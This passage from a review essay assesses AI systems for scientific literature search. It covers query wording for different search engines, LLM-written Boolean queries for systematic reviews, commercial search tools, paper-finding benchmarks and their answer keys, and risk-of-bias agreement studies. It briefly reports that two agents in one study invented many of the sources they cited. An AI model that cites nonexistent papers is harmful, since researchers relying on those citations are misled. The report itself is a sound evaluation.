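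On a benchmark of mixed subjects, the best of these models raised BM25's nDCG from 45.0 to 56.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Contriever's from 45.5 to 56.5. The gain for Qwen3-Embedding, a stronger dense retriever, was much smaller, from 61.5 to 64.1, which suggests that query wording matters less with a better search engine.

Yuan and colleagues then compared the successful queries for each engine and found that they were similar in meaning but worded very differently. They conclude that a style learned for one engine does not transfer reliably to another. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the differences between the queries. A direct test would run the queries written for Contriever on BM25 and count what BM25 retrieves.

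For Contriever, training worked best when people told the model exactly what kind of query to write. For BM25, naming the engine and letting the model work out the rest was slightly better, probably because BM25 appears so often in language models' training text. The specialist knowledge involved is about search engines rather than biology or physics.

Instructions alone did not always improve retrieval. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to write the document-like queries that suit Contriever, the average score on a second benchmark fell slightly, from 28.8 to 27.4, whereas a model trained by Yuan and colleagues raised it to 35.0. The trained model helped on SciFact and on a collection of COVID-19 papers but made almost no difference on a set of nutrition and medical queries.

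An agent can also make up for a poor first query by trying again. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) compares one search by a dense retriever with an agent that uses the same retriever repeatedly. The agent scored 8.7 points higher on nDCG but took an average of 107 seconds per query, compared with 0.67 for the single search. An AI Scientist that already spends hours on a project could reasonably spend that long on an important search, such as a novelty check.

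### How much depends on knowledge of the field

The best form for a query depends largely on the search engine, and a general model can often write queries in that form with little help. In Li and Zhao's test, a change that included a plain instruction to write keywords more than doubled the number of target papers that appeared in the results. The search service can also put queries into the right form, as the EMBL AI Librarian does, so the agent planning the research would not need to know how the engine works.

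Knowledge of the field matters more in choosing a query's content than its form. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, tested this by separating questions that a model could answer from those it could not, then having the model add material to each query before the search. With Llama 3 8B and BM25, adding an invented answer raised nDCG on a set of web questions by 4.0 points when the model knew the subject, but lowered it by 1.1 when it did not. Paraphrasing the question was safer, raising nDCG by 1.8 points on familiar subjects and leaving it unchanged on unfamiliar ones.

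The search engine therefore also affects how much subject knowledge a model needs to write a query. A model that queries Contriever with a fake encyclopaedia entry has to supply facts, and wrong facts can lead the search to the wrong documents, whereas a keyword query needs only the right terms.

The biomedical results were less clear. On questions from BioASQ, an invented answer raised BM25's score by a point or two whether or not the model knew the real answer. It lowered Contriever's score by 1.9 points when the model knew the answer and by 10.0 when it did not. However, scores on the unfamiliar questions were much higher to begin with, so they had further to fall. Abe and colleagues also used models that are now very old, and they measured whether a model knew the answer, which is different from knowing a field's vocabulary. A researcher may not know whether metformin prevents dementia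 but still know which terms to search for.

*PaperSearchQA* comes closer to measuring the effect of vocabulary. Its trained agent did worse on reworded questions, and using a dense retriever barely changed the results. The agent therefore probably needed better search terms rather than a different search engine.

Prior knowledge can also lead an agent to pursue a wrong guess for too long. Hsu and colleagues examined questions that GPT-5.5 answered correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 did not. Both models used remembered names to widen their searches. If a name led nowhere, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and return to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for the same wrong candidate. Both are general models with broad knowledge, so the difference seems to lie in how they responded to evidence that a guess was wrong.

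Burgess and colleagues' claim that query writing needs specialist understanding is therefore partly right. Vocabulary depends on the field, and searchers who don't know it get worse results from a keyword engine. But none of these experiments varied one model's knowledge of a science while keeping the engine fixed, so they do not establish that builders must add such knowledge to a capable general model. They more strongly support setting up the engine properly and writing queries in the form it handles best, both of which take less work.

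## Comparisons with the searches of professional reviewers

An information specialist, a librarian trained in databases, usually does the searches for a systematic review, and this work gives some idea of what a literature-search module would have to do. *Development of an Evaluation Instrument on Artificial Intelligence Search Tools* (Canada's Drug Agency, 2024) reports that the search work for one review takes 30 hours on average, with a range from 2 to 219. It includes interviewing the researchers about their question, testing terms, translating the query for each database and documenting the search.

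Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* that these specialists may know little about a field when they start and have to learn enough of it quickly. But they know how databases work and have a method for finding the vocabulary they lack. Burgess and colleagues' "specialist domain understanding" therefore leaves out much of their skill.

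### Building a query step by step

Suppose a team wants to know whether vaccinating people against rabies before exposure produces a good immune response. The specialist first splits the question into concepts, often using PICO (population, intervention, comparison and outcome). Here the useful concepts are rabies vaccination, timing before exposure and immune response.

Next, the specialist lists words for each concept that might appear in a title or abstract, and looks up the matching subject headings. PubMed's headings, called MeSH, come from a fixed vocabulary and describe what a paper is about whatever words its authors chose. The specialist then joins the terms for one concept with OR, which widens the search, and joins the concepts with AND, which narrows it:

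```
("Rabies Vaccines"[Mesh] OR
  (rabies[tiab] AND (vaccin*[tiab] OR immuniz*[tiab])))
AND ("Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis"[Mesh] OR "pre-exposure"[tiab])
AND ("Antibodies, Viral"[Mesh] OR antibod*[tiab] OR immunogenic*[tiab])
```

The tag `[tiab]` restricts a term to titles and abstracts, and the asterisk allows any ending, so `vaccin*` finds "vaccine" and "vaccination".

The specialist now tests the query against papers the team already knows belong in the review. Say there are ten and the query finds seven. One of the missing papers is too new to have subject headings and uses the British spelling "immunisation". Another describes vaccinating veterinary students but never uses the term "pre-exposure". The third reports "neutralising titres" instead of "antibodies".

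Adding `immunis*` fixes the first problem and brings in few irrelevant papers. Adding `veterinar*` fixes the second but brings in many papers about vaccinating dogs, which someone must then reject. For the third, the specialist might drop the immune-response group, because abstracts don't always mention every outcome a study measured. The revised query finds all ten papers, but this overstates how well it works, because the specialist used those same papers to repair it. Keeping a few known papers aside for a final test gives a fairer measure.

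Real queries are usually longer. The survey *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) says that queries with dozens of clauses are common and that even experienced specialists can struggle to write good ones.

Reviewers put recall first because a review is meant to represent all the evidence, and the studies a search misses may differ from those it finds. They can remove irrelevant papers during screening but can't use it to recover papers the search missed. In one collection of about 70 medical reviews, the specialists' queries had an average recall of 84.4% and a precision of 2.1%, which means reading about 48 abstracts to find each relevant one.

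### Language models as query writers

*Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT on that collection and on a second set of 40 search topics. Some prompts gave only the review's title, while others added an example of a good query from another review. A "guided" prompt took the model through several steps, starting from a paper known to be relevant.

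ChatGPT's queries were more precise than the specialists' but found far fewer of the relevant studies. The researchers still thought the queries were promising for rapid reviews, where a team has little time and can accept missing some papers. They also found that ChatGPT was poor at suggesting MeSH headings.

In *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) then failed to reproduce the results for six of eight query types on the second set. The original team responded with a larger rerun, using ten models. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025) compares the three studies. The table gives percentages, and the second and third rows are for GPT-3.5.

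| Queries | Recall, title only | Recall, with example query | Precision, with example query | Recall, guided by a known paper (second set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 2023 | 12.9 | 50.4 | 7.5 | 51.7 |
| Repeat, 2024 | 8.4 | 13.9 | 28.4 | 3.5 |
| Reassessment, 2025 | 34.2 | 51.1 | 10.6 | 64.4 |
| Human specialists | 84.4 | 84.4 | 2.1 | 72.4 |

The 2025 team traces most of the disagreement to two choices. The 2024 study did not check that the queries were valid, and many returned nothing as a result, whereas the rerun let a model try up to 20 times to produce a working query. The 2024 figures therefore understate how well a system can do if it can see an error and try again. The 2024 study also picked the paper for the guided prompt at random, while the original used the one that worked best. The other guided figures are therefore too high, because a searcher can't be sure in advance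 which paper will work best.

Combining the guided queries from every known paper avoids that choice. With GPT-3.5, this raised recall to 73.6%, about the same as the specialists', but precision fell to 0.02%, or one relevant paper in 5,000.

The choice of model mattered as much as the prompt. On the second set, with an example query, GPT-3.5 reached 28.6% recall and the newer GPT-4 only 0.6%. A real rabies topic in the study shows one way recall can be this low. GPT-4 and two other models required each paper to mention "systematic review" or "meta-analysis", so they searched for reviews like the one being written instead of the studies it needed. More knowledge of rabies would not have fixed this misunderstanding of the task.

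OpenAI's o1, the only reasoning model tested, avoided this mistake and did best overall. Its recall on the first collection ranged from 43.4% to 65.5% depending on the prompt, and it did worse with an example query than with its best prompt that had none. Wang and colleagues also report a score that counts recall more heavily than precision:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,PR}{9P + R}$$

o1's best prompt scored 0.197 on average across the reviews, and the human queries scored 0.050. A reviewer who needs every relevant study would still choose the human queries, because they find 84.4% of them. Someone who wants a good sample of the literature might prefer o1's queries, which return roughly nine abstracts for each relevant one.

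### Newer experiments

Nasser and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, follow the specialist's procedure one step at a time. It stated the review's objective, extracted the PICO elements, chose the main concepts, listed keywords for each and joined them into a query. Average recall over 81 medical reviews was 87%, and 62 of the queries found every included study. They compare this with 10% for GPT-4o asked directly for a query.

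The result suggests that written instructions can supply much of the specialist's method. But the test was easier than a real review. The model worked out each objective from the title and abstract of the finished review, which may mention details that nobody knew when the review began. Nasser and colleagues also excluded reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records, and they did not measure precision.

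Results differ in computer science. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (Achkar, Gollub and Potthast, 2026) gathered 1,212 reviews and ran simplified versions of their published queries on titles and abstracts. The human queries had a recall of 34.2%, compared with 9.9% for queries that GPT-4.1-mini wrote from a single prompt. A small dense retriever, given the review's title and objective, reached 70.2% recall in its first 1,000 results.

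The human queries were at a disadvantage because the simplification removed subject headings and other database features. The papers counted as relevant were also those each review cited, which can include background reading that the query was not meant to find. The test was easy for dense retrieval because it could return 1,000 results, about 1% of the collection. It still did better than BM25, which reached 51.2% under the same limit, so searching by meaning may be a useful addition for high recall.

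*AutoBool* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to write Boolean queries for medical reviews. It aims for high recall with reasonable precision, whereas DeepRetrieval's reward largely ignored precision.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini are small models from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence about current frontier models. The poor scores also come from single attempts, whereas a search agent can revise its query after seeing the results, much as the specialist does.

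### Commercial tools against finished reviews

Researchers can test a complete search tool by giving it the question from a finished review and counting how many of the review's included studies it finds. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026), presented to the US National Academies in May, summarizes such tests. Across 18 studies of 22 tools, median recall was 17% and median precision was 7%. Recall ranged from 0 to 97%, so the median is a poor guide to any one tool. The underlying review searched for studies only up to October 2025.

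*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) reports one of the more detailed tests. Elicit is a commercial tool that searches for papers by meaning and screens them with a language model. In February and March 2025, the researchers gave it the questions from four recent reviews. For each question, Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, then screened them against criteria the researchers had adjusted to match the review.

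The "eligible studies" below are those in the original review plus any extra ones that Elicit found and that met the review's criteria.

| Review | Eligible studies | Among Elicit's 500 | Kept after screening | Elicit's recall | Original search's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 27 | 16 | 27.6% | 96.6% |
| Physical activity programmes | 51 | 24 | 13 | 25.5% | 98.0% |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 40 | 36 | 69.2% | 92.3% |
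| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 | 16 | 35.6% | 91.1% |

Elicit missed 125 of the studies in the original reviews. It lost 91 in the search and 34 in screening, including one whose score fell exactly on the cut-off. Semantic Scholar, the index Elicit searched, contained 76 of the 91, so most of these losses came from how Elicit ranked papers or from the limit of 500.

Lau and Golder report an average precision of 41.8% for Elicit and 7.6% for the original searches. This comparison is unfair to the human searchers because it measures Elicit after screening and the original searches before it. Among Elicit's 500 unscreened papers, the known eligible studies make up about 6% on average, close to the figure for the original searches. Elicit's higher precision therefore came from its screening.

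Elicit's own figures are much higher. Staff from Elicit and Pfizer tested the search on 888 Cochrane reviews, which are medical reviews known for strict methods. They used each review's title as the query and reported an average recall of 95.0% (Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, November 2026). The product may well have improved since early 2025, but the abstract gives neither the number of papers returned per search nor the precision. These details matter because Elicit now lets users gather up to 40,000 papers for a review, and a longer list can raise recall even if the ranking is no better. The reviews were also fairly small, with an average of eight or nine studies each.

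Another vendor, Nested Knowledge, reports both recall and precision for its search tool. The tool found 76.8% of the studies in a set of Cochrane reviews with a precision of 1.81%, according to *Human‐in‐the‐Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review*. On a second set of 19 reviews, recall was 79.6% and precision 0.47%. These are also a company's results for its own product, but they show how much reading is needed to reach that recall.

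There is less evidence on Undermind, which searches repeatedly and follows citations, and Consensus, which answers questions from papers. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Nekolaichuk (2026) designed a test of Undermind against 50 reviews in exercise science, searching every question twice, but was still analysing the results when the work was presented in June. Booth notes in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification* that Elicit, Undermind and Consensus all rely heavily on Semantic Scholar. A paper missing from that index could therefore be missing from all three, which may limit the benefit of using them together.

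### Whether repeated searches agree

A systematic review has to report its search so that others can repeat it. Elicit acknowledges that searching by meaning is less transparent and reproducible than a keyword query, and has added Boolean and MeSH searches for this reason. McGill University found that Consensus can give a different answer when a user repeats a question. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in August and September 2024 in which librarians gave identical prompts to six general chat tools. Most of the tools gave different librarians largely different papers. The librarians used free versions that are now out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

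A single human query is a noisy standard for judging a model's query, because human searches vary too. For *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, two information specialists repeated 43 published database searches. One specialist's record count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 searches, and the other's did in 21. Writing a new query leaves more room for disagreement. In *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies*, two librarians used the same text-mining tool to build searches for one review, and one search found 83.9% of the relevant records while the other found 38.7%.

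### What a finished review can measure

Adam notes that researchers can evaluate automated searches only against studies that somebody has already found. This leaves out any study that everyone missed, and it can penalise a tool for finding one that the reviewers overlooked. Lau and Golder avoided the second problem by checking with the original reviewers. Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the four reviews had missed, including four fertility trials that were in neither MEDLINE nor Embase, the two main medical databases.

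Even so, a finished review is a strong test of recall in medicine, because few other answer keys there come from such a thorough search. How much recall a searcher needs depends on the purpose of the search. In *Better AI Search Rubrics*, the librarian Tay argues that evaluators should state whom an evaluation is for, because a student exploring a topic and a systematic reviewer need different things from a search tool. An AI Scientist looking for a laboratory protocol could use a tool that misses most of the alternatives, but that tool would be unsafe for a novelty check.

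## Benchmarks of finding papers and their answer keys

Adam's warning about finished reviews applies to any test of paper finding, because somebody has to decide beforehand which papers count as correct. The newer benchmarks for search agents mostly cover computer science. The benchmarks' builders compile the answer keys using reference lists, experts' choices or a language model's ratings. Agents score poorly on nearly all of these benchmarks, partly because of their own failures and partly because of flaws in the keys.

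### Finding one paper or a complete set

*AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 1,000 problems and a search tool covering more than three million papers. In 600 of the problems, the agent must identify a single paper from scattered clues. One problem gives three clues about the paper. Its author had earlier posted a preprint on predicting ordered points along long, thin shapes in images, it uses an algorithm that compares observations using a shape with sides one unit long, and the three main directions of variation in its learned vectors account for about a third of the total variance.

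Annotators collected clues like these from appendices, proofs and tables. They reworded the clues to prevent easy keyword matches and dropped any the puzzle didn't need. In 60 cases they changed one clue so that no paper fits, and the agent has to recognise this.

The other 400 problems ask for every paper that meets a set of conditions, about nine papers on average. The score is the overlap between the agent's list $A$ and the answer key $B$, known as intersection over union:

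$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose nine papers are correct and an agent returns 15, including two of the nine. The two lists contain 22 different papers and share two, so the overlap is 2/22, or 9.1%. Recall is 2/9, or 22%, and precision is 2/15, or 13%. Overlap can never be higher than recall or precision, so an overlap of 9% doesn't mean the agent found only 9% of the correct papers.

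When the benchmark came out in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best accuracy on single papers, 9.39%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overlap on sets of papers, 9.31%. By then, leading agents could score above 80% on BrowseComp, a test of hard questions about the general web.

Those figures come from models running in one simple agent with the supplied search tool. Xiong and colleagues also tested a few commercial products on 50 randomly chosen questions of each type. OpenAI's Deep Research answered 11 of the 50 single-paper questions correctly (22%), and a lucky sample is unlikely to explain the whole difference from 9.39%. Li and Zhao's keyword agent scored slightly higher in September, at 24.6%, but on an easier collection.

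Running the same agent many times evidently lets it find many papers that it misses on a given run. AutoResearchBench's project page, *High-Difficulty Academic Research Benchmark*, reports that Kimi K2.5 scores 6.0% with one attempt per question and 24.2% when a question counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct. The second figure is an upper limit on what a real user would get from 16 attempts, because the user couldn't tell which answer was right.

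Longer searches were less useful. GPT-5.4 scored 7.44% on single papers with about six rounds of searching, while Kimi K2.5 took 27 rounds and scored 4.69%. Extended reasoning lowered the overlap score of all three models that Xiong and colleagues tested with and without it.

The single-paper questions were chosen to be hard, and any that a simple rewording would make easy were removed. A researcher looking for a half-remembered paper usually knows its subject or main claim, which these questions omit on purpose. The questions that ask for a set of papers are closer to ordinary research, so the low overlap is the more worrying result.

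### Covering a topic

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the core papers of a whole field. It used 72 highly cited surveys about language models and gave each survey's topic to seven deep research agents, which are general search agents that make many searches and write a cited report. The answer key for each topic was the set of papers in the survey's diagram of the field, 53 on average.

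The best agent, OpenAI's o3, recovered 20.9% of these papers, and 29.3% of the papers it listed were in the key. In a later retest, none of three newer agents recovered more than 25.1%. They raised recall mainly by listing more papers, and the published scores imply that at most about 16% of the papers listed by the agent with the highest recall were in the key.

In 119 of the 504 runs, the agent retrieved the survey that the answer key came from. Zhang and colleagues don't count the survey as a correct paper, but an agent that opened it could have copied much of the answer from its diagram, which makes the low recall more surprising.

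*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,111 requests into four kinds. PaperScout, the small trained agent described earlier, did best overall, with a recall of 35.2%. It found 45.1% of the correct papers when the request was for work using a particular method, but only 23.9% when the request set explicit boundaries, such as one domain, task or family of models. An older agent, PaSa, did best on these requests, with 24.2%. The first 100 results from Google Scholar contained 1.0%.

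Bounded requests are probably hard because a paper just outside the boundary is difficult to distinguish from one just inside it, whether by search engine or by reading the abstract. A novelty check is often a bounded request. For example, it may need to find studies of a drug in one organism and exclude studies of the same drug in another organism.

The agents' main advantage was that they ranked correct papers higher. PaperScout's first 25 results contained 21.4% of the correct papers, compared with 10.3% for a single dense search. The gap was smaller in the complete lists, at 35.2% against 29.3%. The answer keys contain at least 44 papers on average, so 25 results can't include every correct paper for a typical request.

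PaperScout and ScholarQuest have the same lead author, and ScholarQuest's answer key may favour PaperScout's way of searching. Pan and colleagues built the key by combining several search services, following citations from the best results and having language models judge titles and abstracts. PaperScout works in a similar way, so a paper that this approach tends to miss could be absent from both its results and the key.

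### Finding papers that inspire new work

*ScholarCatalyst*, from October 2026, tests how well systems find papers that would help a project before anyone has found the solution. The researchers who led the projects decided which papers counted. A single dense search put 48% of those papers in its first 20 results. The best agent built on a model that predated the projects put only 42% in its first 20, even though it could use the same dense retriever without limit.

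Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to similarity of topic. The papers that researchers credited were no closer in meaning to the research question than related papers they rejected. Sending more queries to a tool that ranks by similarity therefore finds more related papers but doesn't show which ones contain a useful idea.

The answer key may exaggerate the agents' disadvantage. Researchers judged only the candidates that software showed them, and the candidates they had not cited came from BM25 and a dense retriever. The key would probably not include a helpful paper that an agent found by an unusual route. The agents also ran on GPT-4.1 and o3, old models that Kim and colleagues chose so that the finished projects could not have been in their training data. Even the Claude Fable 5.1 agent from the first section scored 51%, only slightly better than the dense search.

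### Specialised agents against general ones

If a general agent with a search tool finds papers as well as a purpose-built system, an AI Scientist has little need for a specialist module. *AstaBench* provides one of the better comparisons because the agents in the table below all searched the same collection of papers. ReAct, which is the basic search-agent loop, and Smolagents Coder, which acts by writing code, are general agents. The results are from 2025.

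| Agent | Model | Computer-science requests | Cost per request | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Paper Finder (specialised) | Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o | 39.7 | $0.063 | 90.7 |
| ReAct (general) | GPT-5 | 26.4 | $0.428 | 82.7 |
| Smolagents Coder (general) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.1 | $0.975 | 52.0 |
| ReAct (general) | o3 | 19.3 | $0.518 | 57.3 |

On the computer-science requests, Paper Finder scored 13 points higher than the best general agent at about a seventh of the cost, even though it ran on older and weaker models. This is strong evidence that a separate module could be useful in 2025. A fixed procedure can use a cheap model for each small step, whereas a general agent uses an expensive model to decide what to do at every turn.

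It's weaker evidence for specialist knowledge of a science, because Paper Finder's builders mostly added knowledge about searching. The same five people led the work on Paper Finder and the paper-finding test, so both may reflect the same assumptions about what a good result looks like.

General agents were already catching up with specialised ones. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 raised ReAct's score on finding the biology papers from 57.3 to 82.7. With only 75 questions, chance could explain the remaining gap between ReAct and Paper Finder. When agents had to find the papers and also answer the biology questions, ReAct with GPT-5 scored 82.7%, and FutureHouse's two literature agents scored 74.7% and 72.0%. Specialised agents kept a lead on long answers about computer science, where Ai2's Scholar QA scored 87.7 at a cost of $0.13 per question and ReAct with GPT-5 scored 79.8 at $0.37.

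Several of Ai2's specialised agents did slightly worse with GPT-5. *AstaBench* suggests that OpenAI may have tuned the model for simple loops like ReAct's, in which case purpose-built procedures could become less valuable as models improve.

A test from August 2026 fits that expectation. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven agents to find measurements of how tightly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein that helps control heart muscle contraction. The answer key was the 19 papers in a table from a 2006 review led by Niederer. Each agent ran five times.

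Claude Opus 4.8, a general model in its research mode, found 53.7% of the papers on average. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%, and Edison, a specialised literature agent, found 29.5%. Edison's lower score may come partly from access rather than skill, since 91% of the papers it cited were free to read, compared with 63% across all the agents. Many of the expected papers date from the 1980s and may be paywalled.

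In *ScholarCatalyst*, dense retrievers trained on scientific papers recovered at least 16 percentage points fewer of the credited papers than general-purpose ones did, which is another reason to doubt that training on science is enough. Both kinds searched the same 191,000 papers, so differences in access can't explain the gap.

### Can a reference list serve as the answer key?

Many benchmarks count a paper as correct if a human author cited it. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) tested this convention on 250 computer-science papers from June 2025. A language model read each paper in full, along with the title and abstract of every work the paper cited, and rated the relevance of each cited work from 0 to 5.

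Only 51% of the references scored 3 or more. Sahu and colleagues then compared them with equally long lists from their own search system. In the two best lists, 86% and 88% of the papers scored 3 or more.

Authors often have good reasons to cite a paper on a different topic. A paper about detecting tumours should cite the paper that introduced the Adam optimiser if it used Adam to train a neural network. A search agent looking for work on tumour detection has no reason to return the Adam paper, but the benchmark will count its omission as a miss.

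This effect has a limit. If a share $s$ of the key is relevant and the agent's measured recall is $r$, its recall of the relevant papers is at most $r/s$. For a measured recall of 25% and a key that is 51% relevant, the limit is 49%, which the agent would reach only if every paper it found from the key were relevant. So an agent that scores as well as the best ones did on TaxoBench would still miss at least half of the relevant papers. TaxoBench's own key should contain fewer off-topic papers than an ordinary reference list, because experts had assigned each paper to a category within the topic.

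The figure of 51% is also uncertain. Nobody compared the judge model's ratings with human ones, and the search system ranks papers using the same text that the judge reads, which is the full citing paper and the candidate's title and abstract. Because both compare these texts for similarity of topic, they are likely to agree. If a human author cites a paper for a detail in its appendix, the citation will look poorly chosen because the judge doesn't see the appendix.

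Sahu and colleagues also found that authors cite themselves or direct collaborators about 2.5 times as often as the best automated lists do. That explains very little of the gap in relevance, because these citations make up only 5% of the references and the judge rated them slightly higher than the others.

Reference lists also leave out relevant work. The best evidence is Kim and colleagues' study, in which researchers credited many papers they had never cited. As with finished reviews, these gaps can penalise an agent for a good find or hide a paper that everyone missed. If the agent's list has a fixed length, the good find may also take the place of a paper that would have counted.

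Agents can reach high recall on reference lists at very low precision. Sahu and colleagues' system found more than 80% of the cited papers by following references outwards from its first results and returning 10,000 papers. The average paper in their test had about 37 references, so roughly 30 of the 10,000 were correct. The system's query was the full text of the finished paper, which researchers don't have when they start a project.

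The troponin study avoids the problem of off-topic citations because Niederer and colleagues had taken a measurement from each of the 19 papers. The leading agent still missed nearly half of them. Its recall ranged from 37% to 74% between runs with the same instructions, so a single search could give a researcher very incomplete evidence. Two of the weaker agents also invented sources. Of the different papers each agent cited, 45% of Qwen3.7-Plus's and 29% of GLM-5.2's did not exist. The other five agents invented none.

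A key of relevant papers may still be incomplete. The instructions limited agents to 20 papers, and Claude Opus 4.8 listed about that many per run, of which about ten were in the key. If the older literature holds 40 papers with suitable measurements, an agent that picked 20 of them at random would match only half of Niederer's 19 on average, even though all 20 were suitable. The experts' table also contained errors. When Romanov and colleagues gave the papers directly to several models, the models' shared disagreements with the table revealed a wrong conversion factor and some wrong experimental conditions.

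I would therefore treat 53.7% as a measure of how closely the agent matched one expert's selection, and as a less certain measure of how much of the available evidence it found.

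## Studies comparing AI and human judgements of evidence

After finding the right papers, a research system has to decide how much to trust them. It must judge whether each study's design or conduct could have distorted the result, and weigh studies that disagree. A system can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. For example, it might notice that half the patients in a trial dropped out, yet settle a disagreement between studies by counting the papers on each side. Medicine has the most developed rules for both tasks, so most comparisons of AI and human judgement come from there.

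### How reviewers judge a single trial

Cochrane publishes the standard tool for rating randomised trials. The current version, RoB 2, divides the risk of bias into five domains.

The first domain is randomisation. Chance should decide who gets the drug, and the staff enrolling patients shouldn't be able to predict the next assignment, or they might steer the sickest people into one group. The second domain covers departures from the intended treatment. Patients who realise they are taking a placebo may start using other painkillers, which would make the drug look weaker than it is.

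The third domain is missing outcome data. If 30 people stop taking the drug because it isn't working and never return, the results from the remaining patients will make the drug look better than it is. The fourth is measurement of the outcome. Patients' knowledge of which treatment they received could affect how they rate their pain, though it would hardly affect a count of deaths. The fifth is selection of the reported result. A team that measured pain after 4, 8 and 12 weeks might publish only the most favourable result, and reviewers usually need the trial's original plan to notice.

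In each domain, the reviewer answers a fixed set of questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". A decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. A high-risk rating in any domain makes the overall rating high. An older tool, RoB 1, has seven domains and uses the ratings low, unclear and high.

Neither tool treats a small sample as bias in itself, because it makes a result imprecise without pushing it in a particular direction. Reviewers consider precision later, when they rate their confidence in all the evidence together, usually with the GRADE framework.

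### Why raw agreement can mislead

Researchers usually test a model by comparing its ratings with those in published reviews. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for GPT-4o on 75 trials, each from a different Cochrane review. The model applied RoB 1 using only the methods section of each trial. The table shows the overall ratings, with "unclear" and "high" combined.

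| | GPT-4o: low | GPT-4o: unclear or high |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane reviewers: low | 7 | 5 |
| Cochrane reviewers: unclear or high | 17 | 46 |

The model agreed with the reviewers on 53 of the 75 trials (70.7%). Labelling every trial "unclear or high" without reading it would have matched the reviewers on 63 (84%).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

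$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

To calculate $P_e$, imagine that each side keeps its own proportion of low ratings but hands them out at random. The reviewers rated 16% of the trials low and GPT-4o rated 32% low. Both would say "low" for $0.16 \times 0.32$, or 5.1%, of trials, and both would say "unclear or high" for $0.84 \times 0.68$, or 57.1%. Chance agreement is therefore 62.2%, which gives

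$$\kappa = \frac{0.707 - 0.622}{1 - 0.622} \approx 0.22$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, which is what the program that never reads would score. Keeping the three ratings separate lowers raw agreement to 50.7% but leaves kappa almost unchanged, at 0.215.

GPT-4o rated 24 trials low risk, but the reviewers had rated 12 of them high risk. An AI Scientist using GPT-4o's ratings would therefore have trusted many trials that experts distrusted.

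When nearly all trials belong in one category, a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero even though the raters agree on almost everything. Readers therefore need the raw ratings to interpret a low kappa.

### The main agreement studies

Kappas were already low in the earliest tests. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) reviews several that used RoB 2. ChatGPT-4 had a kappa of 0.16 on 157 trials, and GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.24 on 100 trials. A third test, on 61 trials in newborns, found a kappa of 0.43.

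Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison, in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*. They gave the full text of 200 trials to ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3, and compared the models' ratings with published ones.

Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, used two human standards for the same 50 trials: the rating in the published review and the rating from a new panel of three reviewers who had not seen the published rating. The table gives kappas for the overall rating. Gandhi and colleagues used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

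| Study | Model | Trials and tool | Human standard | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75, RoB 1 | Cochrane reviews | 0.22 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models | 100, RoB 1 | Cochrane reviews | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models | 100, RoB 2 | Reviews in leading medical journals | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3 | 50, RoB 2 | Published reviews | 0.14 |
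| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3 | 50, RoB 2 | New panel | 0.23 |

The models' results look less poor when compared with people's on the same task. According to Nyrhi and colleagues, trained reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other on RoB 2. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, the new panel and the published reviews agreed on 54% of overall ratings, with a kappa of 0.36. On missing data, outcome measurement and selective reporting, the panel agreed slightly more closely with the model than with the published reviews, but with 50 trials, those differences could easily be due to chance. On departures from the intended treatment, however, the model's agreement with the panel was close to zero (0.03).

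The published ratings also contain clear mistakes. One trial in Gandhi and colleagues' data is rated high risk in one domain but low risk overall, which breaks the tool's rule. Even a perfect assessor would have a low kappa against ratings this noisy, so these studies cannot show how far the models are from the right answer.

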